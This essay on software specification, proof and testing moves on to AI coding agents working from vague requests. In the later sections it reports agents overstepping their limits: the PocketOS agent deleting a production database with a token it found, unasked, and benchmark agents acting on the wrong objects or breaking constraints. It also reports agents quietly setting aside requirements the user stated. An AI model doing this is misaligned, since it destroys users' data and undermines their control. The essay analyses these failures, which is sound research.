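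The pilots' manual didn't clearly distinguish touchdown itself from the system sensing touchdown. Ladkin reproduces the manual's description in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*. In it, the spoilers extend at main landing gear "touch down", which a pilot could easily take to mean the moment the wheels meet the runway. Ladkin recommends listing every variable that stands for a condition in the world and adding a separate "sensed" version, so that a reader can see where the two might differ. He finds eight internal variables of this kind in the manual's account of the braking system, or six after removing those that can be derived from the others.

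The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. They listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. After the left gear made contact, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over the remaining 1,275 metres. If it had slowed at the same average rate from its first contact, at 170 knots, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop and had 2,030. This calculation is rough, and a 40-metre margin is too small to show whether prompt braking would have prevented the accident.

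There was also no obvious way to improve S. Lowering the 6,300-kilogram threshold would have made D2 true more often but weakened the protection against the spoilers opening in the air.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification can also misstate what people want, even when every assumption about the world is true. Lahiri distinguishes two ways this can happen. The specification may reject a correct program, which makes it unsound, or accept an incorrect one, which makes it incomplete. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, because a specification that accepts every program is sound and one that rejects every program is complete.

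Programmers tend to notice unsoundness because their correct programs fail, but incompleteness can go unnoticed because incorrect programs also pass.

Lahiri's example is a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which the language model GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. It had two conditions:

1. Every element of the result appears in both lists.
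2. The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the right answer, [2, 3], but also [2], [3] and an empty list. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, so a verifier would certify it. The specification is sound but incomplete. The repair is to make the first condition require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

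An automated check found this gap using examples of inputs with their correct outputs, without needing the program. The specification is sound on those examples if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, the check alters the outputs and calculates the share of wrong ones that the specification rejects. Suppose the correct output is [2, 3], and the check changes it to [2, 3, 4] and [2]. The specification above rejects [2, 3, 4] because 4 is not in both lists, but accepts [2], so it scores 50%. Across the evaluation, the check also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

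The score depends on which alterations the check uses. If the check had only added wrong elements and never removed right ones, the "common elements" specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri accepts that the alterations have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Someone who knows what the user wanted also has to supply the correct outputs.

### What can be specified fully

Some programs, such as a routine that sorts a list of numbers, can have a specification that is both sound and complete. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it an empty list would pass as the output for any input. Together, the two conditions allow only one correct output for each input.

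Sorting allows this because the requirement concerns only the program's own input and output, so D needs to include little more than the assumption that the computer works. Even here, "fully specified" covers only the result. A routine that takes a century could still meet the two conditions, and if the office sorts staff records by surname instead of plain numbers, the conditions don't determine which of two Smiths comes first. The office could add conditions for running time and the order of ties without learning anything about the outside world.

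The payroll program is different. The office can specify exactly how the program calculates £1,091 from a salary and a leaving date. But the woman is owed that amount only if she left on the date in the records, and no condition on the program's output can guarantee that she did. A more detailed specification can require the program to check the date against a second record, but then that record has to be right.

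### Whether the specification can come first

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argue that writing the specification and building the program have to proceed together. The satisfaction argument might instead suggest a fixed order of work, in which engineers find R and D, derive S and then hand S to a programmer.

A specification may change while the program is being built, for two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change. For example, a specification may put no limit on the size of a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first out. But if the programmer builds the stack from an array (a block of memory of fixed length), it has a maximum depth. Second, a choice made while building may suggest an addition. If the programmer of a text editor uses an existing pattern-matching routine for the search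 command, the specification could also offer users the routine's wild cards, symbols that stand for any text.

Swartout and Balzer use the example of a controller for a package router. In the standard version, packages slide down a branching set of pipes, and the controller sets the switches ahead of each package to direct it to the right bin. The natural specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and two may end up so close together that a switch can't move between them. No controller can then meet this specification. The designers have to permit some misrouting and specify what the controller should do when it happens, such as report the misrouted package and avoid misrouting others as a result.

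A defender of the fixed order could argue, more convincingly for the router than for the stack, that the original specification was wrong and that the remedy is to study D better before writing S. The router's trouble comes from the physical world, and an engineer who had studied the pipes would have known that packages bunch up. Nobody can build a stack without limit, but the stack's depth limit comes from a decision that the programmer has not yet made when the specification is written.

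The wild card example is a weaker argument for necessity because nothing forces the designer to accept the extra feature. The feature also changes existing behavior. If an asterisk matches any text, a search for an actual asterisk returns the wrong result, and the program no longer meets the original specification.

"Inevitable" is too strong for a sorting routine, but the arguments hold for much software that runs into physical or technical limits. They do not undermine proof, because the specification may change many times during development as long as the final proof relates the final program to the final specification. The people who wanted the original specification still have to decide whether the final one is good enough.

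### Bugs in verified systems

Programs are still rarely proved correct, so evidence about how well proof works in practice is limited. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers, which must agree on their data even when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. The rules they follow to agree are called a protocol, and protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

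The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code, testing it with simulated network and disk faults, and comparing the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code linking the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | A server accepted a duplicate of an old message and overwrote newer data |
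| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocol | 0 | |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false domain assumptions. The server that accepted the duplicate message, for example, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but it ran over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Another server relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part of one. A third bug closely matches the stack example from 1982. When another computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered what the function computed, not how much memory it used.

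The specification bugs were cases of incompleteness, as in the "common elements" example. IronFleet's code prevented a server from carrying out a request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the property they had set out to prove as not including the protection. They added a comment to the code to say so. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail, because it tested a condition that was already certain to be true at that point.

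The tool bugs were more alarming in principle, because two faults in IronFleet's tools together made the build tool approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. One fault crashed the prover and the other hid the crash. Both were in supporting software, outside the part that checks proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in verified systems and found none, which is good evidence for verification. In a year of bug reports from four mature unverified systems, they found protocol bugs in every system. They suggest that redundancy explains the difference, since a verified component can violate a verified property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has another that happens to hide it.

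The overall gain from this is less clear. Only 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled from the unverified systems were in the protocol, compared with 230 in data storage and 160 in management tools. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the mature systems have far more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that the verified systems should be compared with systems that engineers checked by other techniques with the same resources. The study has no such comparison, so it can't show that proof was the best use of the effort.

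Antithesis takes a similar view in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026), which is about the protocol that Verdi implements. The company thinks that programmers would produce vastly more bugs if they started without a formal specification, but that the finished code is only as reliable as the assumptions of the people or models that write it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the shim-layer bugs also support it.

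### What end-to-end proof removes

If the bugs occur where verified code meets unverified code, one remedy is to verify more of the system, including the compiler that translates the program and the design of the processor that runs it. This may seem to make matters worse, because each layer needs its own specification, and the definition of a programming language can fill a book. An error in any of these specifications might invalidate the result.

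*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains how a system can fail even when each of its parts has a valid proof. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a list that has 100. The program's proof assumes that the language returns a safe default value. The compiler's proof assumes that no program ever does this, so the compiler may produce any code, including code with the program's safety checks removed. Both proofs are valid, but they rely on different definitions of the language.

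Engineers can detect a mismatch between a program's proof and its compiler's proof by joining them in a single proof system. If the program's proof relies on a property that the compiler's proof doesn't establish, the combined proof fails. If the combined proof succeeds, any errors left in the definition of the programming language don't affect the final result, because the definition is only an intermediate step. A sceptical auditor therefore doesn't have to read the definition, and needs to inspect only the specification of what the whole system must do and the assumptions on which the proof rests. Engineers have built small systems this way, including a light bulb controlled over the internet, with one proof that covers all its digital parts.

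This would have caught several of the bugs in the study. An accurate description of UDP allows repeated messages, so a proof that included it would have failed until the programmers handled them. This approach would not have caught the error that allowed a request to run twice, because that error was in the top-level specification. For the Warsaw landing, even a proof covering every chip in the braking system would have had D2 among its assumptions, and somebody would still have had to ask whether D2 was true of a banked landing on a wet runway.

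### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a mathematical limit on checking programs. The limit does not rule out proofs of correctness, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Sorting every list correctly is such a property, unlike being shorter than 100 lines. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

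As with the choice of a contract, the obstacle is that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will ever stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for correct sorting. For any program M and input x, we could build a new program that first runs M on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list with a routine known to work. The new program sorts correctly if M stops on x, but never gives an answer if M runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether M stops on x, for any M and x, so no such checker can exist. The same construction works for any property that a program with no outputs lacks. If such a program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

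So even a sound and complete specification does not come with a checker that can judge every program against it. But the theorem is about one algorithm that has to handle all programs. It leaves several things possible:

- **Proofs about particular programs.** A person or a machine may well find a proof that this sorting routine is correct. The theorem says only that no method is guaranteed to give the right verdict every time.
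- **Checkers that sometimes decline to answer.** A checker can be right whenever it says "correct" if it may also say "don't know". Programmers then rewrite the code until the checker can follow it.
- **Programs designed to be provable.** Engineers can use a restricted language in which the hard cases don't arise. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen, in which AI models turn written descriptions of network formats into specifications in such a language. A verified tool then generates the program from the specification. The system has produced programs for reading 20 standard formats.

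The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states. In practice, it is more useful to write programs with their proofs in mind than to expect a checker that works on every program.

### How much testing is enough

A test runs the real program on particular inputs, on a real computer with a real network, so it can expose a false assumption that a proof relies on. It leaves every other input unexamined, though statistics can partly compensate for this.

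Suppose each use of a program fails with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance that a single test succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a program this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

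Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n has to be about 3/p. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests, or about 30,000, and all of them have to succeed. If one fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7/p, and if the programmers then fix the bug, they have a new program and strictly speaking should start testing again.

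For software that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of flight systems to be rarer than about one in a billion per hour. Excluding that rate by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would still need more than three centuries.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) used arithmetic of this kind to argue that statistical testing can't establish such reliability for life-critical software. They also considered a way round this, in which separate teams write several versions of the program and the system compares their answers. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, they would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But different teams may make the same mistake on the same hard case. To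 confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates, testers would need about as many hours as they had hoped to save. A program may well be this reliable even though testing alone can't show it.

### When the tests are not representative

The 3/p rule depends heavily on both of its conditions. Suppose the office runs 30,000 payslips through its new program from March to November and finds no errors. It might conclude that fewer than 1 payslip in 10,000 will be wrong. But a bug in the program's bank holiday rule makes every December payslip wrong, and those are one payslip in twelve, so the true failure rate is over 8%.

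If tests leave out a kind of case that makes up a fraction f of real cases, they give no information about those cases. When the tests find no failures and establish that the failure rate on the other cases is below p, they show only that the overall failure rate is below about p + f. More tests of the same sort lower p but not f.

The tests in this example aren't independent either. All the payslips in a monthly run share one date, so a run of 5,000 payslips counts as only one test for a date-handling bug. To exclude a fault that affects one payday in twelve, the office would need to test about 35 randomly chosen paydays. It has tested nine, which were not chosen at random.

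The same caution applies to experience in service. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had made 6,721 flights. Even if its braking systems had responded promptly on every earlier landing, the 3/p rule would exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 2,240 landings, and only for landings in the same mixture of conditions. Those flights were poor evidence about a fast, banked touchdown with a strong tailwind and water on the runway.

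Testing on a representative sample of inputs doesn't predict how often software will fail when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In Verdi, a client could put line breaks into a request so that the server read one command as several. Ordinary users might never do this by accident, so a test that imitated ordinary use would give a low failure rate, but an attacker could cause the failure every time.

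Testers can use the same approach. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that deliberately repeats messages, reorders them and interrupts writing to disk, and it detects 13 of their 16 bugs. The office could likewise find its bug by running a single December payday, while random sampling might need dozens of tries. But these tests do not measure how often the program will fail in use, and they work only for dangers that someone has thought of.

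## What user instructions leave out and what AI agents do about it

A proof or a test can check software against a formal specification, even an incomplete one. Most people who use AI agents write less precise requests, such as "remove duplicates". An agent given that request could turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

Lahiri gives two conditions that a user who wants the second answer could add. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. These conditions exclude 1, 2, 3, 4. But they still allow 4, 3, 1, because neither restricts the order of the result, and they allow 1, 3, 4, 4, because neither restricts how often a number can appear in it.

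The example contains two kinds of gap. "Remove duplicates" is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings, and the order of the result is missing. An agent can find an ambiguity by reading the request closely, but to find missing information it has to know what a complete request would have contained.

Gaps also differ in what they are about. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues separate the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (the inputs, sources and tools it should use) and the constraints (what it may and may not do). Their tasks include these examples:

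| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The request asks for a "suitable" summary of a file instead of a line count | The request names the file but not what to produce |
| Context | The request for a sales report refers to the available sources without saying which is authoritative | The request gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
| Constraint | The request bans clearly secret material, but the tools for reading profiles look like part of the job | The request omits the ban |

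### What people type

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) examined 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the bug or the desired feature and added at most limited context, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the problems in two standard benchmarks for coding agents gave so little information, so the benchmarks probably overstate how well agents do in ordinary use.

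Kim and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match what real users type, without changing the code to be fixed or the tests. All seven models they tried solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The loss was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

They then removed one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, the steps to reproduce the fault, system details and other extras together made a difference of only 1.8 points, while removing the desired behaviour caused a drop of 8.0 points. A developer who types "this crashes on empty input" would therefore do better to add what should happen instead, such as returning an empty list, than to add the operating system version. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting them. Only about 5% of real requests contained this kind of information. Whether the wording was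 formal or casual made no consistent difference.

The study used only the first request of each session, and users may supply missing details later. The agents could also read the whole code base. Existing code often shows what a function should do, which probably explains why requests with so little detail lowered scores by only a few points.

### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues removed more information by editing the tool descriptions and the messages that tools return as well as the request, so an agent had fewer other places to find the answer. Each of their 48 tasks has a full version and six versions with a gap. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Success requires both completion and compliance.

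| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Some of this drop reflects caution, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask one counted as incomplete. Gaps in the context also cut completion sharply and made the agents process the most text, perhaps because the agents searched through possible sources.

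Gaps in the constraints, by contrast, cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but they broke the rule in every task they finished. Checking only for completion would not have revealed these violations.

The 73-point figure is easy to misread because the compliance score also covers constraints that the request leaves out. When the request omits the ban, the 4.7% compliance rate measures how often agents follow a rule they have never seen, by chance or by inference, and is not evidence that they ignore rules. None of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint succeeded, which suggests that the forbidden route was also the obvious one, and a person new to the job might well have taken it too.

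The ambiguous constraints are a fairer test, since they gave the agent at least some warning. Agents complied in 46.6% of these runs, about half the rate with full instructions. But some of the ambiguous versions also describe a forbidden tool as though it were part of the job, so they mislead the agent as well as leave something unspecified. The clearest result is that agents given full instructions followed the rule in 98.7% of runs.

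Success with incomplete instructions was also partly luck. When instructions left something out, agents using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the tasks, but in all three on only 11.0%. One correct result from a vague request is therefore weak evidence that the same request will work again.

### Acting on the wrong object

An agent that misreads a request for a summary wastes a few minutes. A wrong guess about which database to delete can cost far more. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench to study this kind of error. It has 69 families of tasks from the running of software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each family has one explicit instruction and 31 variants, for 2,208 instructions in total. The instructions vary in three respects:

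- **Intent clarity:** how plainly the user states the action, in four levels.
- **Target certainty:** how precisely the user identifies the object, in four levels from a full name to a phrase like "the old one".
- **Blast radius:** whether the instruction places the action on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people.

Ji and colleagues switched off approval prompts, so the agents could act without anyone's consent. After each run, an automatic check compared the system's state before and after the run and recorded whether the agent had crossed a boundary, either by acting on the wrong object or by doing more than the task required.

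The paper's abstract gives the rate of boundary crossings as 55.8–67.8% of runs, but its summary of findings gives that range as a share of "acted runs", in which the agent did something. The detailed results support the summary, because dividing the crossings by the number of acted runs reproduces the range. As a share of all runs, the crossings are 27.0–46.3%.

| Harness and model | Agent acted | Crossed a boundary | Crossings as a share of acted runs |
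|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The paper defines every run as a safe success, a boundary crossing or neither, so the three shares should total 100%, but the printed shares total between 115% and 121%. The separately reported action rates agree with the first two shares, so the error is probably in the third, which the table above doesn't use.

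Target certainty mattered most. When the instruction fully named the object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. A steep fall is to be expected, because a guess among several candidates will often be wrong. How often agents guessed is more informative. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was clear and 36.4% when it was vaguest, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 barely changed, going from 82.9% to 81.3%.

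The possible damage barely affected how often the agents acted. Across all configurations, they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. A careful engineer would be slower to guess about a shared system. However, the two versions differed only in the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspected the system would have found no difference.

These rates describe agents working without supervision on instructions that are mostly vague by design. They aren't estimates of how often agents cause accidents at work. Only one action per task counts as correct, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes have chosen a defensible alternative.

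### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues give the PocketOS incident of April 2026 as a real example. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's production data in a post that Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes at length. LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) dates the post to 25 April, and Crane wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

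By Crane's account, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the live customer database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

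Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an instruction that did not enforce the intended staging-only scope. Crane's account partly supports this. When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. But the scope was a secondary problem, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

In its reply, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the deletion, though whoever wrote it would surely have wanted it to.

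Both news reports rely on Crane, who had a dispute with his suppliers. The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible apology whether or not it is accurate about what led to the action. The missing safeguards are easier to assess. Crane didn't know what the token could do, so he could not have accounted for it in his request. A token that could change only web domains would have prevented the deletion, however vague the request.

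### What agents ask about

An agent that lacks information can ask for it. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the agents in AM-Bench asked for clarification, but did not answer their questions. To estimate the effect of answering, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full version of the task.

For example, suppose an agent runs 100 tasks with a missing goal. It asks a question and gets no further in 30 of them, and succeeds in 10 of the other 70. If it succeeds in 80% of tasks with full instructions, the estimate adds 24 successes (80% of 30), raising its total from 10 to 34.

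On this basis, answers to the agents' questions would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing. When a constraint is missing, they would raise success only from zero to 3.2%, and compliance would reach just 9.4%. The likely reason is that a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop an agent from working, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that each answer supplies everything missing from the request. A user who is asked which files to include will name them but may never mention that one of the folders is off limits.

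Similarly, the agents in UnderSpecBench asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often when the possible damage was greater. Ji and colleagues explain that a vague target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, while a warning that the system is shared doesn't suggest any specific question.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes it easier to ask by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this.

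### Asking with examples

TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, asks the user to judge examples rather than answer open questions about what they want. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, shows the user a proposed output, and asks whether it is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

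If a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates", an AI agent could run several candidate programs on 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, notice that some return 1, 2, 3, 4 and others 1, 3, 4, and ask whether 1, 3, 4 is correct. A "yes" or "no" would settle which reading the user meant, even if the user hadn't noticed that the request was ambiguous.

In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It mainly measured whether the developers could tell right code from wrong code, which people need to do before they accept a program, rather than whether the model wrote better code.

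The method works only when the candidates disagree. If every candidate assumes that the list contains only numbers, no test will reveal what should happen when it contains a name. Separate teams writing versions of the same flight program can likewise all make the same mistake. Examples of outputs are also a poor way to find missing constraints, because a program can return the right list after reading a file it should have left alone.

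### When removing a detail helps

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found that more detailed prompts do not always produce more correct code. They deleted one stated constraint from each of about 1,200 programming problems and gave both versions to ten models.

On HumanEval, a set of problems with very short descriptions, the share of correct programs fell by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, whose longer problems include input formats and worked examples, it fell by only 0.9. Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to repetition in the longer descriptions. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a set of distinct positive integers that meets certain conditions. Without the words "distinct positive", negative numbers would be allowed and there might be no smallest sum. But a worked example gives 3 as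 the answer for two numbers, which suggests that the numbers are 1 and 2.

Repetition may not explain the whole difference. The models solved far fewer of the longer problems to begin with, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. GPT-5-mini lost about 10% of its correct answers on the short set and 8% on the long one. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 10% and 3%.

The average change on LiveCodeBench is also small because improvements partly offset failures. Per model, deleting a constraint broke about 39 correct programs and fixed about 29 incorrect ones. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city on a road network in the shortest distance. The original description limits each road to a billion units, and one model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. When Akli and colleagues deleted the limit, the model used the right method. They think the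 large number had led it to a familiar but wrong solution.

This explanation may plausibly fit some cases, but there is only weak evidence that it is common. A model's output can change when almost any part of a prompt changes, so some wrong programs will become right by accident. Akli and colleagues point to 27 problems in which deleting a constraint helped at least two models. Across roughly 1,055 problems, the ten models had 294 such improvements in total. If these had been spread randomly across the problems, about 30 problems would have improved in two or more models. The study supports repeating important information in more than one form much more strongly than it supports leaving it out.

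### Stated requirements that agents set aside

An agent can also fail to meet a requirement the user did state. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe cases where an agent considers a design that meets the requirement, then settles on one that does not, for a reason it treats as acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for choosing a good enough option.

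In one task, a program converts data field by field, and some fields fail to convert. The agent had to write a function that repairs the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. It first considered the correct approach, applying the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge all the new data into the old, which could overwrite good fields. In its written reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of its 69 tests.

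Wang and Zhang adapt the satisfaction argument to explain such cases. The agent's design meets the requirement only under a premise the agent has added. In this case, the premise is that a program can "preserve" a field and still change its value. They found four types of reason in the agents' reports: reading the requirement another way, assuming that some cases won't arise, accepting a weaker version, and deciding that the requirement conflicts with another.

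Asking an agent to check its own work did little, perhaps because it still accepted the added premise. Wang and Zhang had more success when they posed as the task's writers. Just before the agent wrote any code, they asked it where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, supposedly so that they could revise the description. In a second message, they admitted the pretence and told the agent to check each choice against the original text. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of tasks solved rose from 44.25% to 50.22%. Asking for the same information without the pretence worked no better than asking nothing.

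How often agents do this is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two other AI systems classified the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where they disagreed. Asking agents for possible revisions may also have prompted them to find some. The improvement in test results is stronger evidence, and suggests that at least some failures come from choices an agent can identify and reverse before it writes the code. Adding more requirements would not have prevented the error in the data-conversion task, because the requirement was already there.

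### Which gaps a better request can close

A more complete request helps most when the user knows the missing fact and only needs a reminder to include it. A developer who reports a crash usually knows what the program should have done, and someone who wants a branch deleted can usually name it. Users also know many of the constraints that apply, and AM-Bench suggests that agents mostly follow the constraints they can see. Users therefore gain a lot by stating limits on access and deletion at the start, since agents are unlikely to ask about them.

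Reminders work best when they are specific. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, argue that users leave out details they know because they don't realise those details matter. General advice to "state the conditions" won't help someone who hasn't thought about whether a list should keep its order. Their system generates a checklist for each type of task, and prompts that followed these checklists gave much better results than the original vague ones. But a language model that could see the correct answer stood in for the user, so the experiment shows how much a complete request improves results, not how complete people's requests would be if they used the checklist themselves.

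Sometimes a colleague has the knowledge missing from an instruction. In *Mind the Intent Gap*, Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026) observe that the person prompting an agent on behalf of a team is often not the one who has it. They propose that a small group from different disciplines write down what it wants before the agent starts building. About ten employees at one company have used the method, and a controlled trial is still to come. The method would at least direct questions to someone who can answer them, which one developer can't do by phrasing a prompt better.

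Other gaps remain even if everyone writes carefully. Kim and colleagues note that users may leave out the desired behaviour because they haven't decided what it is. Crane did not know what his token could do. In such cases, someone has to decide or find out, and a clarifying question may produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose an agent runs the December payroll and asks the office clerk which payment date to report to HMRC. If she doesn't know the rule about bank holidays, she will probably say 24 December, the day the money leaves the account. The agent would then have a clear instruction, but following it could lose an employee part of her benefit.

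## Why people monitoring software miss faults

The clerk who gave the wrong payment date had a question to answer, but a person monitoring software more often gets a report, a stream of approval prompts or a finished program, and has to find the fault unaided. They can fail for four separate reasons: the fault may not appear in anything they see, they may not know enough to recognise it, they may have stopped looking closely, or they may recognise it only after the damage is done. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. For example, adding missing information to a report doesn't help if the clerk has stopped reading reports.

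### What sub-postmasters could see

Sub-postmasters run local branches of the British Post Office under contract. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. Every four or five weeks the sub-postmaster counted what was there. When the count fell short, the Post Office often demanded the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of people for theft or false accounting.

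In the High Court, 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The judge, Fraser (2019), accepted evidence in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that 22 different bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Horizon did not alert sub-postmasters to the bugs, and some went undiscovered for years.

One of these bugs affected a branch that took £100 from a customer for a top-up in 2017. The first attempt timed out and the second worked, but Horizon treated the branch as owing £200. Fujitsu suggested in its note on the fault that it might be a user error, although the logs clearly showed the failed first attempt.

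A sub-postmaster in this position saw a £100 shortfall, which looked the same whether an assistant had stolen the money, somebody had pressed the wrong key or the software had counted a payment twice. To tell these apart, she needed to see what had produced the total. She could view or print individual transactions, but the printout for one busy day was a very long till roll. Only the audit data recorded which keys had been pressed, and even the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which charged for it. Fraser concluded that sub-postmasters could not identify the causes of shortfalls without the Post Office's cooperation.

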